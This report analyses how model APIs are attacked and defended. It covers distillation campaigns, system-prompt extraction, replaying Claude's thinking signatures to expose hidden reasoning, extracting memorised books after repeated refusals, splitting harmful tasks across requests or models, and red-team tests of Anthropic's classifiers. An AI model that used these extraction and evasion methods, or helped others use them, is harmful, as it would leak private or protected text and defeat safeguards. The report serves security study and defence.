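### Many accounts with modest traffic

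At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged under 860 a day, or about one every 100 seconds around the clock. A programmer who leaves an automated coding assistant running could easily send as many. Moonshot spread its 300,000 relayed requests over 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six a day per account.

A limit on each account does little to prevent this. A limit of 400 exchanges a day would have stopped the programmer, but Alibaba could have kept up its peak rate with 7,500 accounts. In February Anthropic described a single reseller network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, enough to send 3 million exchanges a day at 150 per account. These are averages, and some accounts were surely much busier than others, but the distiller can spread its queries evenly across accounts.

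The accounts come from a market that serves many people besides AI developers. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), drawing on research by Zilan Qian, describes students, professors, programmers and hobbyists in China who want American models but can't buy them directly. Resellers open accounts in bulk and supply foreign phone numbers and a way to pay in local currency. They sell access through proxies known as transfer stations, sometimes at 70 to 90 per cent below the official price. They can charge so little partly because they collect free sign-up credits, split one subscription among several people, or secretly substitute a cheaper model.

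Resellers also sell records of their customers' conversations. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another of the developers it accuses, trained on exchanges bought from data vendors. It says that MiniMax went further and used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax. A developer can therefore distil a model by training on other people's conversations with it, without sending any queries itself.

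### How much distillation explains

The American agencies describe distillation as the critical core of the accused companies' work. Lambert, writing on the day of Anthropic's February announcement, doubted that it was crucial. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, but Moonshot's and MiniMax's more substantial. He estimated that those two companies had together gathered 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used 20 billion tokens for the comparable stage of training, and he thought ten times as much would be reasonable.

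On the same assumption, the 151 million exchanges later attributed to Alibaba would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. This estimate is very rough because no outsider has published the exchanges' average length or the share of them that Alibaba used for training. Still, it makes the campaigns harder to dismiss as small.

However, the number of answers a developer collects is a poor guide to how much they will help. Interconnects notes that a teacher's answers sometimes make a student worse, for reasons that researchers find hard to predict. The best current models also depend on reinforcement learning, in which the student generates its own attempts and learns from the results. Another model's answers can't replace those attempts, though the teacher can score them. Distillation probably helps most when a developer's model lags in a particular skill and the developer can copy good examples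 of it.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, also argued that nobody had shown how much distillation contributes. He pointed out that DeepSeek had some of China's most powerful models but far fewer exchanges with Claude than its competitors. That was a fair reading of the February figures, but the September report attributed 80 times as many exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks of July 2026, which weakened his argument. Those exchanges still can't explain the models that DeepSeek had released before then.

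Anthropic says its own research found large gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also says that a student can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking from conversations that hardly mention either subject, without acquiring Claude's safeguards. Sokhansanj wants the US government's AI testing centre to examine whether this is true. The cleanest test would be to train the same student with and without the teacher's answers and compare the results, but only the accused developers could do this for the models in dispute.

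### Finding distillers and raising their costs

Identity checks make accounts more expensive to replace. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational users, security researchers and start-ups because fraudsters had exploited the programmes for these groups most often. It can also demand proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale. But Uren reports that resellers forge documents and, when forgery fails, send agents to low-income countries to recruit real people to complete the check. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

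To detect copying, providers look for patterns in traffic across accounts. In Anthropic's example, one prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of close variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that somebody is building a training set. DeepSeek's accounts had shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw the company redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

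Detection works less well when the prompts come from real people. Krishna and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize nonsense queries so that the API could return random answers to them. It was about 99 per cent accurate on the kind of nonsense it was trained on, but they warned that it would help only if attackers couldn't easily collect genuine queries. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi collected them from their own customers. The conversations SenseTime bought are even harder to detect, because the traffic Anthropic saw came from people who wanted the answers for themselves.

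The agencies also advise American companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation. A distiller who gets an error message knows to switch accounts, but might train on a slightly worse answer without noticing. The same advisory says the Chinese companies check the quality of the responses they collect in order to catch such changes. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation is less likely to check. If the provider subtly altered an answer about visa rules, the travel company could pass it on to a traveller without either of them knowing it had been altered.

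### Marking or spoiling the answers

A watermark is meant to reveal copying afterwards. In the version that Krishna and colleagues tested, the API deliberately answered one query in a thousand wrongly and recorded those queries and answers. A model trained on the API's answers tends to memorize some of the wrong ones. On one task, a copy trained for ten passes through the data reproduced 87 per cent of the planted errors, compared with about 3 per cent for a copy trained on unmarked answers. The watermarked copy was only one point less accurate on ordinary questions.

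The watermark can give the owner evidence of copying, but only after the copying has happened and only if the owner can query the suspected copy. Krishna and colleagues expected a careful attacker to escape detection, for instance by distilling the copy again with different queries, or by giving random answers to any question that exactly matches one in the harvested data. They tested the watermark only on attackers who took no such precautions. Honest customers also receive some of the watermark's wrong answers.

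Antidistillation sampling, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University proposed in 2025, is meant to make a model's answers less useful for training another model, the student, while keeping them useful to users. Because the provider doesn't know what the student will be, it uses two copies of a small substitute model and adjusts the weights of one to make it slightly worse at the skill the provider wants to protect. Training on tokens that the worse copy rates as more likely than the normal copy does should harm a student, so the provider makes its own model more likely to choose those tokens when it generates an answer.

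Suppose the teacher gives one word a probability of 0.50 and another 0.45, and the second is harmful enough for the method to multiply its weight by 1.35. Its weight rises to about 0.61, making it the more likely choice. The same multiplier would raise a word with a probability of 0.001 to only 0.00135, so nonsense stays rare. If the provider uses larger multipliers, the student learns less but the teacher also makes more mistakes. The published tests used small open models, and the provider has to assume that its stand-in resembles the real student. Later researchers have tried changing only the sentences in which a model plans its next step or expresses uncertainty, to preserve the quality of the rest. A distiller might undo some of this by having another model rewrite the answers before training, much as Zhipu cleaned its harvested data.

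### Anthropic's October claim

Anthropic's recent defences concentrate on reasoning traces, which are especially valuable to distillers because they show the steps towards an answer. Anthropic withholds the full traces, but distillers had repeatedly induced Claude to reveal them. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic said that, with new safeguards, distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, a reduction of about 90 to 99 per cent (*New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times).

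That figure covers reasoning, so distillers may still be collecting as many ordinary answers, which are enough for the basic method. The report also doesn't explain how Anthropic measured the reduction or which periods it compared. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognizes, so a method it hasn't discovered would make the reduction look larger than it is. Some distillers may have moved to other providers. A large fall is plausible because Anthropic had closed specific routes to the reasoning, but so far its size is the company's own estimate.

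Anthropic also claims a false positive rate below 0.1 per cent. The effect on honest users depends on whether that rate applies to accounts or to requests. If it applies to accounts, up to 1,000 in every million innocent customers would be affected. At a rate close to 0.1 per cent of requests, a programmer who sends 860 a day could face a false alarm almost daily.

Defences can also burden honest developers without raising false alarms. Developers often edit long conversations, for example by summarizing old messages to save space. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that distillers also edited conversations, to get at the hidden reasoning. The API therefore now returns an error if anything before a piece of reasoning has changed. Developers can ask it to drop the reasoning instead, but they may then pay for many more output tokens. Honest developers have to adapt their software, although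 Anthropic offers its own ways to summarize a conversation and to change its tools partway through, and unedited conversations can be cheaper because the API reuses more stored work. The rule applies to everyone on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on several other models it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, where Anthropic finds abuse most concentrated.

### The comparison with Mythos

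In September Anthropic said it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which the public could call. All the campaigns it described had targeted models on general sale. We would expect this if restricting access prevents distillation. A reseller can't open thousands of accounts for a service that accepts only selected organizations, and with so few customers unusual patterns of use should be easier to spot.

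But this was not an experiment, and the models differ in more than who can call them. Distillers could get very good answers from Opus, a Claude line on general sale, so they had less reason to attempt something harder. Zhipu's behaviour fits this explanation. It tried to copy computer-security skills from Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, and gave up when Fable's safeguards got in the way. Its employees then switched to an older Opus model and a competitor's model, which they judged less well protected. If every strong model were restricted, distillers might put much more effort into reaching one.

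Anthropic could also have missed attempts on Mythos. Outsiders had reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor in April, despite the restriction. Even for Fable, the public accounts are hard to reconcile. The American agencies say Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic says in its report that only one of its distillation cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and the case it describes is Zhipu's. Both accounts could be true, because the report covers selected cases.

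Restricting access also means giving up most customers. The US government briefly imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before lifting them at the end of June. Uren thinks the controls probably would have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they effectively kept everyone from using the models. Lambert expects leading developers to keep selling access through APIs, and other companies to train on the answers for as long as they do.

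## Hidden text that the model itself can read

Distillers took reasoning from Claude that Anthropic had tried to hide from every customer. Companies that build on a model also try to hide their system prompts from users, and developers don't mean to release the books and private records in their training data. An API can't protect this text the way it protects the weights. The model can't recite its weights, because it runs on them without ever receiving them as text. But it does receive the system prompt as text and can reproduce some of its training data from memory, and anything it can reproduce may end up in a reply.

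A bank's server checks permission before it fetches a balance, but the model behind a travel company's assistant already has the hidden text when it starts to answer. It reads the hidden system prompt and the traveller's message as one sequence of tokens. Labels mark which part came from whom, and developers train models to follow the company's instructions when they conflict with the traveller's. But the labels don't restrict what the model can copy into its answer, so only the model's training and any filter on its output can keep the hidden text from the traveller.

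### System prompts

In an early systematic test, described in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) gave 11 language models known prompts and sent each one up to 105 simple requests, five written by hand and the rest paraphrased by GPT-4. They counted a prompt as recovered if their best guess contained at least 90 per cent of it. They recovered 86 per cent of the prompts from GPT-4, at less than $1 each, and 68 per cent from the most resistant model. Several of the models, including GPT-4, received the system prompt and the user's message with a marked boundary between them, but this did not prevent the leaks.

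An attacker also has to know whether the text is genuine, since a model can invent a plausible system prompt. Zhang and colleagues compared the answers to different requests, because a model is unlikely to invent the same text repeatedly. They trained a second model on known prompts to judge from the agreement between answers whether the text was genuine. For most of the models they reported in detail, over 90 per cent of its confident guesses were correct.

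Three years later the problem is still widespread. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) covered 363 models offered through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models through one API. Each model's system prompt contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, tried to extract the code. It succeeded with 296 models, failed with 50, and could not test the other 17. Working unattended for one stretch of about five and a half hours, the agent added 59 models to its total.

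These figures don't measure how often a typical application leaks. The catalogue includes many little-used models, such as ones adapted for role play, and each counts as much as a leading model. A model counted as leaking if it revealed the code once in any number of attempts. The code also had no meaning, and a model might be less likely to reveal a password or a medical record. On the other hand, the 50 models that didn't reveal the code were tested only with the methods the agent tried, and the 296 included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

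The agent succeeded only when a reply contained the exact code, so a simple filter that blocked any such reply would have prevented all 296 successes without having to assess anyone's intentions. But an attacker facing that filter could ask for the code in an altered form, which the audit did not count. Zhang and colleagues had already recovered what appeared to be the system prompts of several commercial chatbots by getting them in translation, since a filter that checks for English sentences may miss them in Finnish. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes attackers who adapt each question to the previous answer, which a filter that checks one message at a time may also miss.

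Telling the model not to reveal its prompt helps only a little. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, gave four leading models prompts and measured how closely an attacking agent could reconstruct them. A plain instruction reduced the quality of the reconstruction by 6.0 per cent, and a longer one that described known attacks reduced it by 18.4 per cent.

The same researchers reported success on all 41 commercial models they attacked, but that claim is weaker because they didn't have the true prompts and relied on agreement between answers. A model trained to describe itself in a certain way would give consistent answers even without a system prompt, and some of these models, called directly through an API, may not have had one. About 27 per cent of the models named the wrong developer when describing themselves. The researchers could check one result, because other people had already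 found the prompt by taking apart Anthropic's coding program, Claude Code. The two texts matched closely in meaning, but anyone who installs Claude Code has the prompt on their own computer, so the API was not hiding it.

OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. Users can work out many of the prompt's rules by watching how the application behaves. OWASP gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose prompt limits transactions to $5,000 a day. A customer gains very little by learning the limit if the bank's payment software enforces it. But if only the chatbot enforces it, a customer may talk the chatbot into ignoring it, which is a serious problem whether or not the prompt leaks. OWASP therefore recommends enforcing such limits in ordinary software outside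 the model, and keeping passwords and keys in systems that the model can't access directly.

Anthropic publishes the current and past system prompts of its consumer Claude apps. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about these releases, regrets that it doesn't do the same for Claude Code. Anthropic loses little by publishing them because its main product is the model. A small company that sells a clever prompt on top of a rented model has more to lose, since a rival who obtains the prompt can rent the same model. OWASP's advice limits the damage from a leak but doesn't give that company a way to keep its prompt secret.

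### Claude's thinking signatures

Long conversations make it harder for a provider to withhold a model's reasoning. The model retains nothing between requests, so the customer's software sends the whole conversation back each time, and Claude needs its earlier reasoning to continue a complicated task. Anthropic's API therefore gave the customer a "thinking signature" that the customer could store and send back but not read. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes the signature as a reference that the API uses to look up the raw reasoning, whereas its support pages describe encrypted reasoning that the customer carries. In both descriptions, the customer holds something unreadable and the service turns it back into text for the model.

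According to the September report, Moonshot saved these signatures, sent them back in new sessions, and got Claude to write out the full reasoning behind them. DeepSeek used the same method to obtain reasoning that the API would otherwise only have summarized. Because the service itself could read the reasoning, neither company had to break the encryption or get into Anthropic's servers.

Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the operating system let it write to files in SYSX. Users could also name a file to receive debugging information. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX.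 The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records with the debugging information.

Hardy considered having the compiler check the file names users supplied, but no rule worked. Users had good reasons to name files in other directories, and some could legitimately write to SYSX. A list of forbidden files would need updating every time somebody created a sensitive one. He traced the fault to the compiler having no way to keep the authority it got from Tymshare apart from the authority it got from the user. It should have used only the user's authority to open the debugging file.

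Hardy's solution was capabilities, the unforgeable tickets that can store Lampson's access matrix. The user gives the compiler a ticket for the debugging file instead of its name. The ticket identifies the file and permits writing to it, so a user without a ticket for the billing file can't make the compiler write to it.

Claude's case resembles Hardy's, because a caller without permission to read the reasoning pointed to it and a service with permission fetched it. But a thinking signature was already much like a capability, since an outsider couldn't forge one and Moonshot and DeepSeek had received theirs through normal use of the API. The problem was that Anthropic meant the signature to let Claude use the reasoning without letting the customer read it, and a language model can be asked to repeat what it has just read. A compiler can keep the two permissions separate because its code never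 prints its own source.

Hardy's example was also a failure of integrity, since the user damaged a file. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) later formally defined the problem and also related it to integrity. But withheld reasoning needs secrecy, and a rule about who may direct a program to a file doesn't determine what the program may disclose afterwards.

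### Tying the reasoning to its conversation

If an opaque reference to a piece of reasoning works for anyone, anywhere, attackers have a reason to steal and save it. Anthropic has since narrowed the conditions under which the API will restore that reasoning for the model.

| What the reasoning is tied to | What the API checks | What this makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The instructions, tools and earlier messages match the originals | Replaying the reasoning in a new session under different instructions |
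| Account | The sender created the reasoning or has a linked account | Moving saved reasoning to new accounts after a ban |
| Model | The model now answering may read reasoning from the model that produced it | Passing a newer model's reasoning to an older one with weaker safeguards |

The conversation check has forced some honest developers to change how they edit long conversations. The account check covers four recent models. Anthropic says it also protects customers, because reasoning can contain private information that nobody notices when sharing a transcript. Under the model check, for example, Claude Opus 5 can't read reasoning from Claude Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's migration guide.

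These checks are ordinary access control, and they run before the text reaches the model. If the account doesn't match, the API removes the reasoning before Claude answers, so no prompt can make Claude repeat it. The two laboratories' method depended on sending a signature back in a different conversation, which the conversation check is designed to catch.

Ideally, Anthropic would also tie each piece of reasoning to a purpose, so that Claude could use it only to continue the task. The conversation check partly helps because, according to Anthropic's documentation, it stops anyone from replaying reasoning under new and possibly hostile instructions. But the check covers only what came before the reasoning, since customers have to be able to add messages afterwards to continue the conversation. If a customer then asks for the earlier reasoning, the account, conversation and model all match,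 so the API gives Claude the text. Whether the customer sees it depends on whether Claude refuses or a classifier blocks it.

Anthropic could close this gap by never returning old reasoning to Claude, but Claude would then have to redo some of that reasoning, which takes longer and costs more. Even that would not protect the reasoning behind the current answer, because Claude has to read it to write the answer. The software in Alibaba's campaign got Claude to write its reasoning into the visible part of the reply, so the campaign didn't need signatures and the API had nothing to match against an account or a session.

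### Memorised training data

A provider can leave out a system prompt or a reasoning trace because each is a separate piece of text, but memorised training data is spread through the weights, so it can't be removed like a file and is present for every request. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues used a simple, repetitive prompt to make ChatGPT produce passages of its training data unrelated to the prompt. The longest was just over 4,000 characters, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

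Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue exactly as in the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the instruction until one worked. They then asked repeatedly for the next passage without supplying any more of the book.

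They counted only long passages, of at least 100 words, that matched the book almost word for word and came in the right order. A model is extremely unlikely to produce such a passage by chance. As a check, they also tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data had been collected, and got nowhere with it. These were the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

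| Model | Share of book recovered (per cent) | Altered instructions needed | Cost of the continuation requests | Longest passage (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8 | 258 | $119.97 | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8 | None | $2.44 | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3 | None | $8.16 | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 | 5,179 | $1.37 | 821 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the results aren't a ranking of the models. The book isn't typical either. They mostly chose titles that an open model was already known to have memorised, and even so, most of their attempts recovered no more than 10 per cent of a book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of four books: this one, *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

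These results matter to copyright holders because the text came out of a commercial product despite its safeguards. They are weaker evidence of a risk to private records. Ahmed and colleagues knew how each book began and had a copy to compare with the output, and someone looking for a stranger's medical history would usually have neither. Famous books also probably appear many times in training data, which makes them easier to memorise. Differential privacy, which limits the influence of a single record, would therefore protect a novel less well than a letter that appears once. Nasr's earlier attack is more worrying for privacy because the attacker didn't need to know any of the text beforehand.

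### What a lower disclosure rate is worth

Providers can fairly reply that training and filters reduce all these leaks. Zheng and colleagues needed an average of 4.8 turns with closed commercial models, compared with 1.3 for models adapted by hobbyists. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*. Google's API sometimes returned only a notice about reciting copyrighted material, until the researchers changed their settings and wording. Such measures also prevent accidental leaks to ordinary users, who try only once.

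But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a one in a thousand chance of success, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − 0.999^N, which is 63 per cent after 1,000 attempts and over 99 per cent after 5,000. The 5,179 altered instructions that failed on GPT-4.1 before one worked were cheap to send, according to the researchers. Ahmed and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 might also grant a request identical to one it had earlier refused.

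Attackers can also reuse a method once it works. One laboratory that Anthropic investigated sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way of extracting its reasoning. Anthropic's defences rejected the vast majority, but the laboratory then ran a larger campaign using the methods that had worked. If the defences had rejected 99.9 per cent of the test requests, about 12 methods would still have worked, and the rejection rate in the test would have been a poor predictor of the rate in the campaign.

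A low success rate gives more protection when failed attempts have consequences for the attacker. If the provider closes an account after 100 rejected requests, an attacker who succeeds once in a thousand attempts has about a 10 per cent chance per account, and will need 10 or 11 accounts on average. That may deter a curious customer, but not a laboratory that buys thousands of accounts. Extracting *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet also took 480 requests for the next passage, and a provider watching the account could plausibly notice that pattern.

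The value of a low rate also depends on how much the attacker needs. A distiller needs millions of reasoning traces, so defences that block 99 per cent of them can make the work far more expensive. Someone after a database password in a system prompt needs only one successful reply. The company can change the password if it discovers the leak, but there is no similar remedy when a model repeats a patient's medical history to a stranger.

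## Misuse through the permitted interface

Someone who wants help with a crime needs only the answers a model API exists to supply, not text the provider meant to withhold, such as a system prompt or a reasoning trace. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a group, apparently linked to Russian state espionage, that used Claude against government and military organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware, and rewrote the malware until the products no longer recognised it. Keeping Claude's weights secret didn't stop the group, because it didn't need them.

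The API did help Anthropic respond. Because the requests ran on Anthropic's servers, the company could identify more than 20 organisations among the group's targets and disrupt the operation. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own machines, the developer would have had no requests to examine and no access to withdraw.

### The case for structured access

Shevlane's argument for structured access depends on that difference. He separates controls built into a model from controls on how people access it. A developer who doesn't want a model used for medical diagnosis could leave medical text out of its training data, but that would also make the model worse at harmless tasks. With an API, the developer can instead turn away customers who want the model for diagnosis.

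OpenAI treated some uses of GPT-3, such as extracting keywords from a passage, as generally safe, banned others, such as spam, and judged those in between, such as writing social media posts, case by case. It also preferred applications with a narrow purpose. For example, a company could build a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions by placing each question in a template that showed the model declining other subjects. The template might fail, but OpenAI could read the prompts passing through its API and notice if the chatbot had become more general than the company had promised.

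The developer can also change these rules later and add a filter for every customer at once, whereas anyone who holds public weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Shevlane reviewed several ways to protect a model that runs on the user's hardware, such as weights that stop working properly when someone alters them. He still considered local copies hard to control.

Critics object that structured access gives too much power to developers, who have a commercial interest in their own decisions. Shevlane replies that publishing a model lets each user use it freely but gives them no say in how others use it, and that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. This reasonably answers who should decide, but the rules must still work against people who intend to break them.

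An API's advantage over open weights may also be temporary for any particular capability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, put open models four to eight months behind proprietary ones. If that gap persists, a filter on the best proprietary model denies attackers a given capability for some months, until an open model can provide it. Software companies could use those months to repair flaws that the model can find, but there may be no comparable repair for a biological threat.

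### Judging a request from its text

A developer who wants to block misuse has to decide which requests are misuse. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argued in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can do this perfectly by judging what a text means.

Their first argument concerns requests for programs. By Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation, no general procedure can correctly determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. Being malware is a property of a program's behaviour, so no filter can correctly sort all possible programs into malware and harmless software.

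The theorem assumes idealised machines with unlimited memory, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. It also doesn't rule out useful filters that make mistakes. For example, a filter could block every program it can't prove safe, even though this would block many harmless ones. Antivirus companies face the same problem and still sell useful products.

Their second argument applies to ordinary text of limited length. Suppose a customer and a model share a code in which "The soup needs more salt" stands for the first line of some forbidden instructions. A filter that checks only the reply can't distinguish this from a real remark about soup. If the filter must also block coded versions of forbidden text but doesn't have the code, any sentence might be forbidden, so it has to block everything or allow everything.

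This proof assumes that the model can apply whatever code the customer chooses. Models often make mistakes when they have to disguise their answers, so an attacker may get worse answers than an honest customer does. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, using two methods of evading Anthropic's filters. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 per cent of a set of hard science questions correctly, compared with 49 per cent under one method and 32.3 per cent under the other. But the gap between the two methods suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

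The proof also covers only filters that judge the reply by itself. A model has to learn the code from somewhere, usually the customer's request, and a filter that reads both the request and the reply may notice it. Glukhov and colleagues said that their second result would not apply to such a filter, and they did not consider filters that examine the model's internal calculations. Anthropic's newer system reads the request with the reply and also examines those calculations, so the proof doesn't show that it must fail or that it will succeed.

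Glukhov and colleagues concluded that developers should treat harmful output as a security problem, and use access control and user monitoring as well as better classifiers. *Large Language Model Safety* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) instead puts misuse under safety and reserves "security" for threats such as hacking, denial of service and data breaches. The classification affects how people test a filter. If a filter is right 99 per cent of the time on typical requests, a security engineer would still want to know how it performs against somebody who searches for the requests it gets wrong.

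### Harmless answers that add up

Even a filter that classified every answer correctly would miss some misuse. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to restore them, contains many functions that ordinary programs also need. An attacker can request these functions in separate conversations, where each answer is harmless and the filter allows it, and then assemble them elsewhere.

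Splitting a harmful task into permitted requests works only if the attacker knows which parts to request and how they fit together. For example, a model will supply every letter of the alphabet, and every forbidden text is made of letters, but anyone who could put them in the right order would already have the text. The danger is greatest when an attacker understands the plan but lacks the skill to carry out some of its steps.

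In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) measured how much a small, weak model could learn from a larger one protected by a filter. They used multiple-choice questions that the filter flagged as unsafe and that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology and chemistry. In one method, the small model sent the larger one a series of related questions that seemed innocent. In the other, it tried to jailbreak the larger model with a prompt that would get past its safeguards.

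They scored each attempt by how much more confident the small model became in the correct answer. If its confidence was q beforehand and p afterwards, the score was

p × log(p/q).

With natural logarithms, a rise from 10 to 90 per cent scores about 2. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent is also ninefold but scores only 0.02, because the small model still assigns the answer a probability below 1 per cent.

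| Small model | Method | Biology score | Chemistry score | Flags per attempt (biology, chemistry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Related questions | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34, 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | Jailbreak | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15, 2.07 |
| Llama 8B | Related questions | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03, 0.11 |
| Llama 8B | Jailbreak | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13, 0.58 |

The related questions extracted more information in every case, though the difference for Mistral in chemistry could easily be chance. They also triggered the filter less often, which would help an attacker whose provider bans accounts after repeated flags. Choosing the right option in a test falls far short of making a weapon, so these results are better evidence about filters than about the danger of an attack.

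A provider could in theory put a firm limit on the total information its answers leak. If each answer leaks at most ε on average, k answers leak at most kε, provided they are suitably independent. Glukhov and colleagues describe a mechanism that enforces such a limit by returning the real answer only some of the time and a blank otherwise. Suppose the answer to the most revealing question would leak 0.5, and the provider wants the answers to 100 questions to leak no more than 0.5 in total. Each answer may then leak only 0.005 on average, so the provider can return the real answer just 1 per cent of the time. A chemist asking the same questions for legitimate reasons would also get a blank 99 per cent of the time.

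The provider could apply the mechanism only to sensitive subjects, so that the trade-off affects fewer people. But the researchers proved that any mechanism with this kind of guarantee makes the model less useful to customers whose questions overlap with the attacker's. The limit also assumes that the provider can count one attacker's questions across accounts, since someone with ten accounts could otherwise get ten times the allowance.

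An attacker can also use the provider's model for part of a task and finish it on a model the provider doesn't control. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave models 300 tasks, each asking for a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus refused. The open models mostly complied, but many of their programs didn't work. So the researchers asked Claude for a working program without the flaw and had an open model add it.

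| Open model | Best success rate alone (per cent) | Success rate with Claude 3 Opus (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3 | 42.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 49.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 31.3 |

Claude wrote only secure code, so a filter on its replies would have had nothing to block. The size of the gain depended heavily on the open model. GPT-4 judged the results, and no security professionals checked its judgments. Jones and colleagues argue that developers should test new models in combination with others, and test them again as other models come out. A provider that does this may learn that its model's harmless answers are useful to criminals, but it can't block those answers without refusing ordinary programming work.

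### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of filters for a narrow set of subjects, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution" of written rules that describe both forbidden subjects and permitted ones, such as the properties of household chemicals. A language model wrote example requests and replies for each category. Other software translated and rephrased these examples and added known jailbreak methods, and the researchers trained the classifiers on the results. If the threat changes, developers can edit the rules and generate new examples.

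One classifier checked each request, and another checked the reply as the model produced it, stopping it if the estimated harm passed a threshold. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a subject. The researchers estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours on the task, although the total could plausibly be as low as 3,200.

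No participant got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. One participant's apparent success came from a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be suitable for general use, so Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version. In automated tests with this version, Claude refused over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts that were not in the classifiers' training data, compared with 14 per cent without classifiers. The new version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on the prototype, not this version.

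Further testing revealed serious weaknesses in this design. Attackers could hide a request among harmless text, or disguise a reply so that it made sense only alongside the request. Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which checks the reply together with the request. They then reduced the computation required by checking most traffic with a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers the model calculates as it writes. In the final system, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger classifier for a further check.

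They counted a bypass as serious if it answered at least six of eight test questions with half the detail of an unprotected model.

| System | Attempts by testers | Serious bypasses | Ordinary traffic refused (per cent) | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038 | 150 |
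| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036 | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

The cost saving is large and easy to measure, but the improvement in security is less certain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious bypasses. If attempts succeeded independently, there would be a 12 per cent chance of seeing one or none. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards partway through.

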